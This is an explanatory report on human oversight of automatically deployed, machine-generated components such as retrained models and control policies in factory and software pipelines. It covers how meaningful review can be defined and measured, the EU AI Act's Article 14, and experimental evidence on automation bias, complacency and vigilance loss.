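# Human oversight of automatically deployed AI-generated components

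## What an operator does when components are deployed automatically

Software companies and some factories now let machines build parts of the systems they run. A program writes a code change, retrains a model or works out new settings for a production line. Automated checks then grade the result, and if the grade is high enough, the new part goes live without human approval. A human operator remains responsible for the running system, and the process relies on them to notice and stop bad parts. This raises the questions of whether the operator actually looks, what they can see, and what it means when they rarely step in.

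In this report, a *component* is a machine-made part of a working system. *Automatic deployment* means putting a component into live use once it passes automated checks, without a person's prior approval. The *operator* is the person responsible for supervising the live system, whether in a control room or on a software team. An *intervention* is any recorded human act that stops, changes, replaces or reverses what a component does. An *override* is an intervention in which the operator substitutes their own action for the component's.

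In supervisory control, a computer adjusts a process moment by moment while a person watches, occasionally changes its instructions, and takes over when something looks wrong. The practice is old, and graded scales of automation go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea teleoperation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales from there to the current levels for self-driving cars and AI agents. A newer difficulty is that the system being supervised keeps changing. A generation ago, a plant operator typically watched a controller that engineers had tuned by hand and then left alone, but an operator today may be watching one that a program installed last week and will replace next month.

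### Four kinds of component

*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese games company NetEase for changing the software that picks posts for users of a gaming-community app. Language models propose ideas drawn from research papers, criticise the ideas, and write the code changes.

A retrained model is a statistical model that a program has refitted to newer data, usually because conditions have changed since the old data was collected. Such models make up much of what large companies deploy. Grubic, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Conveyor* that about 44% of the pipelines in Meta's deployment tool carry machine-learning models.

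A control policy maps sensor readings to machine settings, such as a slightly lower screw speed at certain temperatures and line speeds. A configuration rule is a value or switch that changes how running software behaves, such as a cap on incoming requests or a flag that turns a feature on. Amazon's cloud division sends configuration values through the same kind of pipeline as code because, as AWS (2021) told the US standards agency NIST, a bad flag can damage a live service just as a bad program can.

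The Amazon and Meta accounts date from 2020 and 2023, and people wrote most of the changes they describe. The accounts are still good evidence about pipelines, because a pipeline applies the same checks whether a person or an AI wrote the change.

### From generation to fallback

Liveline Technologies, a subsidiary of the car-parts supplier Cooper Standard, runs a factory system that illustrates every stage. Its software controls extrusion lines, where machines push molten plastic or rubber through a shaped die to form a continuous profile. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that has run in automotive plants since 2023. Its authors work for Liveline, which paid for the project, and all of its figures come from internal company dashboards that no outside party has audited, a limitation the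 paper acknowledges.

The system manages over 200 pairs of models on 10 production lines. Each pair serves one product on one line and consists of a physics model, or digital twin, and a control policy. The twin takes 120 time steps of inputs, such as barrel temperature and screw speed, and predicts the next 30 steps of outputs, such as the dimensions of the part. The control policy learns to choose settings by trial and error on the twin instead of on the real line.

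Generation starts with the Conductor, a scheduling program that checks a plant's whole inventory once a week. It starts retraining when performance has slipped past a threshold, when someone has changed the equipment, or when enough new data has accumulated. Equipment or process changes lead to 68% of retraining cycles, and drops in performance lead to the other 32%. The program first screens the data packages and rejects 8–12% of them. It then trains several twins with different architectures, keeps the best, and trains several policies against that twin using four learning algorithms.

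The number of new components this produces is unclear because Gu and colleagues give an average of 3.2 cycles per product per quarter without specifying whether a product that runs on several lines counts once or once per line. If each of 200 product-line pairs goes through 3.2 cycles, that is 640 new components a quarter, or about 49 a week. If each of the 20 products in their illustrative plant counts once, it is about five a week. An operator with a production line to run could study five a week, but won't study 49.

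The automated test is a backtest, in which the program runs each candidate twin against recorded production runs held out of the training data. If no twin passes, the system selects new data and tries once more, and a second failure ends the cycle. Overall, 78% of retrained models pass. Software pipelines have a similar stage. At AWS, for example, a change goes through tests of its individual parts, then of the whole service, and then a trial in a copy of the live environment with the same alarms.

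Passing is not enough for promotion at Liveline. A retrained model must also beat the version in use on aggregate measures and clear fixed thresholds. The score for a control policy is

S = 0.3 R + 0.2 C − 0.5 |Δ|

where R is the reward the policy collects for holding outputs on target and within limits, C is a standard index of process stability (the distance from the average output to the nearest specification limit, divided by three standard deviations), and Δ is the gap between the settings the policy suggests and those actually observed on the line, a penalty the company calls an operator-trust term and without which operators at one plant overrode 23% of policies.

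This scoring can overrate a candidate in two ways. First, the reward formula uses the twin's predicted outputs, so an error in the twin can mislead the policy during training and then inflate its score during grading. Second, the candidate with the best of many noisy scores tends to have been lucky on the test data. Zhang and colleagues describe this problem at NetEase, where a lucky winner becomes the baseline for the next round and recorded scores keep rising whether or not the product improves. They call this the KEEP ratchet. Liveline's tournament has the same structure, but its fixed thresholds limit how far a candidate can advance by luck alone.

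Liveline releases the winning pair by sending it to controllers inside the plant. According to the company's engineers, cited in *Liveline Technologies* by Parvizi, Brehm and De, these controllers can keep running stored models for several days without an outside connection. A pair serves a single line, so there is little to phase in. A mistake in a cloud service can affect far more users, and AWS spreads a release over four or five business days. It starts with machines that handle at most 10% of a region's requests, then moves through larger and larger groups of regions. At Meta, 97% of the pipelines for services that run in containers (self-contained packages of software) deploy with no manual step. In early 2018 the figure for Meta's services was 12%.

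Once the component is live, most of the monitoring is automatic too. Liveline's software compares incoming sensor data with the data the models trained on. Meta's checks compare updated machines with those still on the old version, on measures from processor load to user engagement, and by default a failed check reverts the release. At Amazon, the alarm that pages an engineer also triggers the rollback, which has often started before the engineer gets to a computer. About 5.4% of Meta's deployments fail, and Grubic and colleagues report that automated checks catch most of these failures in the early phases, with little or no effect on users. The faults left for a human are therefore mostly those that didn't affect any measure with an alarm on it.

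A fallback takes over when the new component is not running. Liveline keeps a classical PID controller running in parallel at all times. This type of controller responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the predicted future error (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*). It takes charge if the learned policy becomes unavailable, if the policy's settings fall outside the permitted range, or if an operator overrides the policy. Software teams usually fall back on the previous version instead, which is a weaker safeguard against a long-standing fault because the previous version may contain it too. A PID controller works on different principles from a learned policy, so the two are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time.

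### Where the person stands

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people need enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do so. People can hold four positions along the pipeline, each with a different mix of understanding and control.

A person who approves a component before release sees the component and its test results and can stop it before it does any harm, but cannot see how it behaves in live use. NetEase requires approval at two points: engineers choose which machine-written candidates go to a live test on limited traffic, and a Launch Review decides which ones reach all users. The approvers see a small, heavily filtered sample. The system completed 1,586 evaluations over several months, and nine Launch Reviews recorded gains. Filtering saves labour, but it also means that everything the approvers see has already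 passed every test. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Users of AI agents that ask permission before risky steps are in the same position. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) calls this role the approver and lists "meaningless approvals" among the role's unsolved problems.

Amazon combines human approval of code with automatic release. A team member must approve every code change before it enters the pipeline, and after that no engineer looks at it again before it reaches customers.

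Vetoing during a delay reverses the default, so the component goes ahead at a set time unless somebody objects. Meanwhile, the operator can look at test results and, in a staged release, early live data. A veto can stop the component from spreading further, but can't prevent its effects on the first users. Amazon's pipelines include the necessary pauses, at least an hour after each first slice and at least 12 hours after the first region. An engineer could use that time to object, but the pause only provides human oversight if someone is assigned to it. According to AWS, most deployments have nobody actively watching them, and the pauses exist so that faults that take time to appear can set off an alarm.

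Liveline's line operators are in the third position, where they watch production and can override the learned controller live. They can see the machine settings change and the product come off the line, which the approver cannot. An override hands control to the PID controller without halting production, but it can't fix the metres of bad profile already made, and it depends on someone watching while the fault is visible. Liveline Technologies' *Product Suite* also lets plant experts constrain the learned controller in advance with simple rules. For Fermilab, the US particle-physics laboratory, Miceli and colleagues recommend that the responsible departments sign off before deployment and that operators then have alarms and a pause-and-resume control. The user of a fully autonomous AI agent has less control. Feng and colleagues describe this user as an observer, who has only activity logs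 and an emergency off switch.

Reviewing afterwards gives the widest view, because the reviewer can compare weeks of output across many components, read customer complaints, and find patterns that would not show up in a single shift. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and give the example of a designer who tracks how a model drifts over many tasks and eventually retrains the model. The reviewer can roll back a component or prevent the next fault of its kind, but the harm up to that point has already happened. At Meta, developers manually revert or patch 0.92% of finished deployments.

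One person may hold several of these positions, and a large organisation will usually divide them among several people. Saying that "a human oversees the system" is therefore rather uninformative without also saying which position that person holds.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Whatever the position, each component is either faulty or sound, and the operator either intervenes or does not. A component is faulty if it is wrong in a way that matters, such as a policy that produces parts outside specification. A policy that only looks unfamiliar to the operator is not faulty for that reason. The table shows the four combinations for a hypothetical plant that deploys 1,000 components.

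| | Faulty (50) | Sound (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator intervenes | faulty and stopped: 30 | sound and stopped: 19 |
| Operator does not intervene | faulty and missed: 20 | sound and left alone: 931 |

Three rates describe the whole table. The *fault rate*, q, is the share of deployed components that are faulty, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The *catch rate*, d, is the share of faulty components on which the operator intervenes, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The *false-stop rate*, f, is the share of sound components on which the operator intervenes, here 19 out of 950, or 2%.

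The fault rate q covers only components that went live, so it differs from the rate at which components fail tests. Liveline's 78% pass rate does not imply a fault rate of 22%, because the models that failed never reached the line and those that passed may still have faults the backtest did not cover. Better tests lower q before the operator does anything.

The other two rates depend on the operator's position and the information available to them. The same engineer might catch a badly written patch when reading it before release but be unable to spot it on a dashboard a week later. Neither rate means much alone, because an operator who stopped everything would have a perfect catch rate and one who stopped nothing would never make a false stop. Under the most demanding standard in Gaube and colleagues' framework, an operator must both step in when outputs are wrong and trust the system when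 it works well.

The harm from a false stop also depends on what the system falls back to. In Liveline's figures, the stability index averages 3.05 under the PID controller and 3.37 to 3.81 under the learned policies, and manufacturers commonly treat 1.33 as acceptable. An operator who overrides a sound policy there loses some precision and little else. The same mistake does far more harm when the fallback is a stopped line or a service outage, so an operator has good reason to hesitate.

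An intervention log covers only the top row of the table. The invented plant's log would show 49 interventions, and someone would have to investigate each one to learn that 30 were right. The log would have no entries for the 20 missed faults or the 931 sound components left alone. Liveline Technologies' *A better way to automate with AI-based industrial controls* lists runs of more than 12 hours without operator interventions among its customer successes, but such a run could mean either that the components were sound or that faults were missed. Grubic and colleagues go further and offer Meta's 0.92% as evidence that automated deployment is highly reliable, which follows only if few of the other 99% are faults that everybody missed.

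## What counts as meaningful review

An intervention log can look the same with a careful reviewer as with no reviewer, so review needs a standard that does not depend on how often the reviewer objects.

### Five conditions and a test

A review is meaningful when the reviewer has the relevant information, enough time to use it, the competence to judge it, and the authority to refuse the component without fear of penalty. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says more abstractly that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes causal power as the ability to influence the system in ways that matter to one's goals, and epistemic access as enough knowledge of the system, its current state and the effects of intervening. It describes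 self-control as acting autonomously and staying attentive to the task, and fitting intentions as wanting to do the task well.

The two lists mostly match. Information and competence together give epistemic access, and authority gives causal power. Time helps with both knowledge and attention. Penalties affect intentions, because an engineer who loses a bonus for delaying a release has a reason to review less carefully. All of these come in degrees, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* acknowledges that the same oversight can be effective in one setting and not in another.

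The conditions describe the reviewer's situation. Whether the review achieves anything depends on whether the reviewer would have changed the outcome if the component had been wrong. This test fits the definition of Gaube and colleagues, who assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

The words "because of the reviewer" matter because an engineer who decides to roll back a release that Amazon's alarm has already reverted changes nothing. A reviewer who refuses 30% of all components at random will stop 30% of the faulty ones without having reviewed any of them. So the test needs a second question, which is whether the reviewer would have let the component through if it had been sound. The catch rate minus the false-stop rate, d − f, accounts for both questions. It is zero for the random refuser and 60% − 2%, or 58 percentage points, in the hypothetical plant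 with 1,000 components.

A reviewer who approves a good code change has reviewed it meaningfully if they would have refused a bad one. The approval alone cannot show whether they would have, so the five conditions are useful because a company can check them before anything goes wrong.

### What resembles review

An operator's presence does not by itself amount to review, though the two are easily confused. An operator at a console with a working stop button has some causal power but may have nothing else that review requires. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an error to treat "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

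A sign-off records that somebody clicked "approve", but not what they looked at beforehand. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the UK regulator has warned that a decision does not escape this restriction just because a human has "rubberstamped" it (quoted in Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*).

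Requiring a reviewer to understand every line is too strict a standard for meaningful review. A learned control policy may have no lines that a person could usefully read, because its behaviour is encoded in many numerical weights. An engineer can still judge it by replaying difficult production runs and checking for settings that change erratically. A reviewer also needs the power to block deployment, which a programmer may lack even after understanding every line of a patch.

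A company can assign legal responsibility by putting a name on a form. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. People seem to notice when they lack those means. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. An employer or a court might still hold someone in that position accountable, regardless of how they feel.

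### Monitoring and intervention

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervention and give preconditions for each. Suppose a new control policy runs an extruder slightly too hot, so the plastic profile comes out brittle.

On this account, monitoring is a signal detection task in which the operator picks up cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in. The cues must first be available. If the brittleness only appears in a laboratory test two days later, the operator has little evidence of it during the shift. The operator must then notice the cues, which is harder when the barrel temperature is one of forty numbers on a screen. Finally, the operator must interpret them correctly. This may be the hardest part with a learned policy, because an unusual setting could be either a fault or the improvement the company paid for.

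Intervention depends on capability and feasibility. Capability covers the operator's authority, skill, willingness to act and understanding of the situation, along with coordination when several people share the job. Feasibility covers whether a suitable action exists at that moment and how much effort, money and risk it involves. Liveline's operators are well placed to intervene because they have a PID controller to fall back on.

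Signal detection theory separates two things that a catch rate mixes together. Sensitivity is how well the operator can tell faulty components from sound ones, and the threshold is how much evidence the operator wants before acting. In the standard model, the evidence from sound components and the evidence from faulty ones form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity is the distance between their peaks:

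sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations. For the hypothetical plant, with d at 60% and f at 2%, this gives 0.253 + 2.054 = 2.307.

Now suppose the managers complain about false stops, and the operator responds by requiring more evidence before each stop, which lowers f to 0.5%. If sensitivity stays at 2.307, the catch rate drops to about 39%, so the operator stops about 20 of the 50 faulty components instead of 30. Total interventions fall from 49 to about 24, even though the quality of the components and the operator's skill haven't changed.

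### Four hard cases

A review is meaningful only for the faults the reviewer can recognise, so it makes little sense to call a review meaningful without specifying those faults. A junior engineer who reads every line of a database change but can't judge it will probably catch a misspelled field name and miss a design that locks the whole database under heavy load. Giving the engineer more to read may not help. Green cites an experiment in which making a model more transparent reduced people's ability to detect and correct its errors.

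Skilled reviewers can also struggle to oversee a system if another company holds the information they need. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examine hiring systems that use an outside supplier's language model to score and shortlist applicants. They conclude that gaps in the supplier's technical information can make it hard for the employer to oversee the system meaningfully, even though its own staff make the final hiring decision.

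Even a competent reviewer has an incentive to approve components when their manager counts approvals per day, because every refusal takes time to explain and lowers the count. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs among the factors that undermine oversight. Such a target raises the reviewer's threshold, as in the calculation above, and may also lower sensitivity, because the reviewer spends less time on each component. A mild target might do little harm, but a reviewer who cannot refuse a component without falling behind has little authority to refuse in practice.

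Checking a random tenth of components is inadequate for catching one-off faults. If the reviewer catches 60% of the faults they look at, they catch only 6% of all faults. Sampling works far better against a fault that the generating program keeps repeating. If the same fault turns up in 40 components and each check is independent, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.94⁴⁰, or about 92%. The real chance is probably lower, since a reviewer who overlooks a fault once may well overlook it again. Still, sampling can be a meaningful review of the program that makes the components, provided that someone fixes the program when a fault turns up. It also fits the time available, since a tenth of Liveline's output is about five components a week even on the higher estimate.

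The reviewer who reads only test results is in the weakest position of the four. Every component they see has already passed, so if they apply the same pass mark as the software, they will never reject anything. They can add something by noticing a narrow pass or a missing test, and more if they can order a new test. But they can't see a fault that the tests never exercised, or one that inflates the score, as an error in Liveline's digital twin can.

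### Green's argument about false assurance

Many laws require human oversight without addressing whether the overseer can do the job. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines the word precisely. Together they suggest that the overseer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm.

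Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. The argument starts from the fact that these rules let an agency use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as a person oversees it. Washington State, for example, lets agencies base high-impact decisions on facial recognition if the decisions get "meaningful human review".

The bargain protects the public only if the overseer can pick out the bad outputs, and Green's central empirical premise is that people cannot do this reliably. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges depart from defendants' risk scores, they frequently do so to detain people the tool had recommended for release.

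Green acknowledges contrary evidence from an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. Green also accepts that better training and design are likely to bring some improvement, for instance by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, but argues that training cannot eliminate automation bias. Eliminating it is too high a standard, because a reviewer who catches 60% of faults is worth having if false stops do little harm, even if some bias remains.

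Green has a better reply, which is that agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict more accurately than people, and then ask those people to check the predictions. On this view, judging a prediction is harder than making one. This is convincing for a forecast of whether a defendant will be arrested again, because nobody can look up the answer at the time, but less so for a plastic profile that an operator can measure with a gauge or a code change that a programmer can run.

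Green then argues that weak oversight also gives false assurance. The main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing if they used their own discretion. The court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges to deal with these problems. It then upheld the sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because if the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the doubts about its quality remain.

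There is less evidence for this part of the case. Green documents how courts, agencies and vendors justified their tools, but does not compare places with and without an oversight rule. Some agencies might have adopted the same tools without a rule, and in those agencies even a weak reviewer could be better than none. Green also argues that the rules shift blame from the officials who choose a system to the staff who run it, which also affects the question of which roles suit operators.

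Green argues that government agencies should have to justify each algorithm in writing, with experimental evidence that people can oversee it, and then win public approval before using it. Green rejects both dropping human oversight and ending government use of algorithms. A company following the same principle would measure its operators' catch rate before listing them as a safeguard. Green's argument is weaker against reviews of many components together after release, because Green defines human oversight as judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a specific decision.

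Green's survey cites European and British guidance on the GDPR under which decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. Regulators thus treat rare disagreement as a sign of poor review. Meta's engineers draw the opposite conclusion from rare reverts, which they take as a sign of reliable deployment. Green trusts neither high nor low override counts, because people often override algorithms when they shouldn't.

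### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU has written several of the conditions for meaningful review into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the current text. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

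- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the reviewer's information, much of their competence, and their technical means to refuse. It does not mention the reviewer's time or any penalty for refusing, and it does not require evidence that reviewers catch faults. A system with a clear display and a good stop button might meet much of the article even if its reviewer approves everything.

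The Act names only one cognitive bias, automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that a duty to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce, and that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes. Awareness may also do little to reduce the bias, since Green cites research in which it persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

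The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second reviewer helps only if both reviewers check. Gaube and colleagues examined a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that each would feel less responsible because of the other.

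None of these duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it concerns quality management.

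Systems on the market before the relevant date get a grace period until their design changes significantly. The recital explaining this does not specify whether routine retraining counts as such a change, which matters a lot for a factory that replaces its models every few weeks.

Under the 2026 regulation, Article 14 does not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, so that software meant only for automation, performance optimisation or ordinary quality control does not perform a safety function. A component still counts if its failure would endanger people or property. A controller that only keeps a plastic profile to size would therefore probably fall outside the oversight duty, unless a wrong setting could injure someone or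 damage the plant.

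## Automation bias, complacency and loss of vigilance

Automation bias is the only bias that the AI Act names, but it is one of several reasons an operator can miss a faulty component. A remedy for one of these may not help with the others.

### One fault and five ways to miss it

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is a failure to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. A *commission error* is following a machine's wrong output despite available evidence that contradicts it. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. The *vigilance decrement* is the tendency to miss more rare signals the longer one watches for them. People who only monitor a system can also lose track of its current state and eventually lose the skill to run it by hand.

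Suppose an operator supervises six extrusion lines, and a new control policy went live on line 4 overnight. When the line runs slowly, the policy keeps the barrel too hot and the plastic degrades. The extruded profile keeps its shape, so the dimension alarm doesn't go off. The only early sign is a falling pressure reading on a second screen.

The operator makes an omission error if they see an empty alarm list, conclude that all six lines are fine, and never open the second screen. A pressure alarm would help, as would a habit of reading the gauges before the alarm list.

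Suppose the plant also has a diagnostic program, which reports that the pressure sensor is broken. An operator who accepts this diagnosis even though another sensor shows the same fall makes a commission error. An extra alarm would not help because the operator already knows about the reading. Displaying the other sensor's reading beside the diagnosis might help, as might asking for the operator's own diagnosis before showing the program's.

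A complacent operator knows that the second screen matters and used to check it every half hour. After three quiet months, they check it once a shift and spend the time on line 2, which keeps jamming. The obvious remedies are to reduce competing work or schedule the checks. Another is to hand the automated task back to the operator occasionally, which *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* tested with ten-minute periods in a flight simulation.

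Even an operator whose only task is monitoring can become worse at detecting problems over time, an effect called the vigilance decrement. For example, someone watching a pressure trace for dips that last a few seconds may spot one in the first ten minutes and miss an identical one in the third hour. Shorter monitoring shifts would help, as would a display that keeps each dip on the screen.

An operator may also see the pressure fall and still fail to save the product, because they haven't followed what the policy was doing and don't know how long the barrel has been hot. After a year without setting temperatures by hand, they might also cool the barrel too quickly and jam the line. Better trend displays would help operators keep track of the process, and regular manual practice would maintain their skill. Lost skill is less dangerous with Liveline's PID controller, because the operator only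 has to recognise the fault and hand control to it.

Intervention logs do not record the faults that people miss, so most of the evidence on these failures comes from simulators, where experimenters plant the faults and know what each person could have seen.

### Students and pilots with a faulty aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed waypoints on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond.

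Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. The students knew the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every error by checking them.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

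Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. But the aided students gave more correct responses over the whole experiment, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68, because they did much better on the 88 ordinary events. On these figures, the aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it was wrong. It would therefore have been worth having as long as it was wrong on fewer than about one event in five. This assumes that every event matters equally, which is rarely true in a cockpit or a factory, and that people would not check a less reliable aid more carefully.

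On average, the aided students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in the aid does not explain the errors. They also don't seem to have put the saved effort into the joystick task, since Skitka found no significant difference between the groups on that task.

The students were earning course credit and had little at stake. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports on simulated flights in which professional pilots of highly automated aircraft had similar opportunities for error. Making some of the pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel responsible.

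*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that pilots in this study and a later one justified shutting down an engine by recalling several indicators that had confirmed a fire, although those indicators had never appeared. A manager who asks operators what they checked before approving a component may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

### Looking without seeing

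*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a task closer to control-room work. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which could develop nine different malfunctions. An alarm announced each fault, and the student had to work out its cause from tank levels, flow rates and histories, then order the right repair. The students had first completed a four-and-a-half-hour training session and passed a test.

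Fourteen students worked without help, and the other 42 had one of three aids. The simplest gave a diagnosis, another also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. The researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses followed by a wrong one.

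Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was well within the students' ability to diagnose. The share who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly among the three aids, but with 14 students in each group, only a large difference would have shown up.

Manzey and colleagues hid each reading until the student clicked on it, so they knew which readings each student had opened. Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. The students who caught the error slowed down sharply when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis.

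In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what they had seen. Eleven had accepted it, and six of these had skipped necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway.

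People can look at information without taking it in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". A company's record of opened pages therefore doesn't prove that anyone reviewed their contents. An engineer can open every chart for a retrained model without taking in the one that matters.

In the second experiment, half of the students also received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. The students' stated trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but those who had seen an early failure kept checking more thoroughly. Only 11 students in total accepted the final wrong diagnosis, so the size of the benefit from seeing an early failure is uncertain.

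Error rates vary a lot even on this one task. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with it in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, so a single laboratory figure can't be assumed to hold in a factory.

### Attention and the irony of monitoring

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Forty people flew four 30-minute simulated sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

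After about 20 minutes of monitoring automation alongside other tasks, people were substantially worse at noticing its failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. Most software engineers are therefore badly placed to catch a fault in a steady system, because they write code while their own changes go live. A dedicated watcher may also miss failures, since these sessions lasted half an hour and a factory shift lasts many hours.

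*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and explains both complacency and automation bias mainly in terms of attention. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, people give the automated task less attention. They may then skip readings, or look at them without taking them in, and rely on the machine's output instead of the evidence. On this account, complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same process, which is influenced by the person, the situation and the system.

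The review found both problems in experts as well as novices. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. However, seeing the aid fail seems to reduce errors more than being told that it can, although students who had already seen it fail still made some errors.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a broader argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that does not depend on anyone being biased. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable at it, then leave people the parts that the designers could not automate. Those parts include watching for rare failures, which people do badly over long periods, and taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over needs more skill than normal running because the process is already behaving oddly, but operators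 have had less practice than they did before automation. They also need time to work out what state the process is in, and may not have it.

Bainbridge also observed that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person, or by weighing more factors, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Green later made a similar point about asking people to check algorithms that predict better than they do. Bainbridge's point applies well to a learned control policy whose settings were meant to be ones the operator wouldn't expect.

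Manzey and colleagues found a small loss of skill of the kind Bainbridge predicted. When the students went back to working by hand, those whose aid had only diagnosed faults or listed actions kept oxygen levels in range better than at the start, thanks to practice. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs did slightly worse than at the start, although their ability to diagnose faults did not decline. The students had used the aids for only two hours, while an operator may use one for years.

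### Rare faults

Automated tests remove the common faults, so an operator mostly looks at sound components. In visual search experiments, people looking for a target in images miss a larger share of the targets when few images contain one. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* attributes the finding to Wolfe and colleagues and notes that the effect occurs even in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

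*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. It also gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The tasks differed in difficulty, so these figures don't measure the effect of rarity alone.

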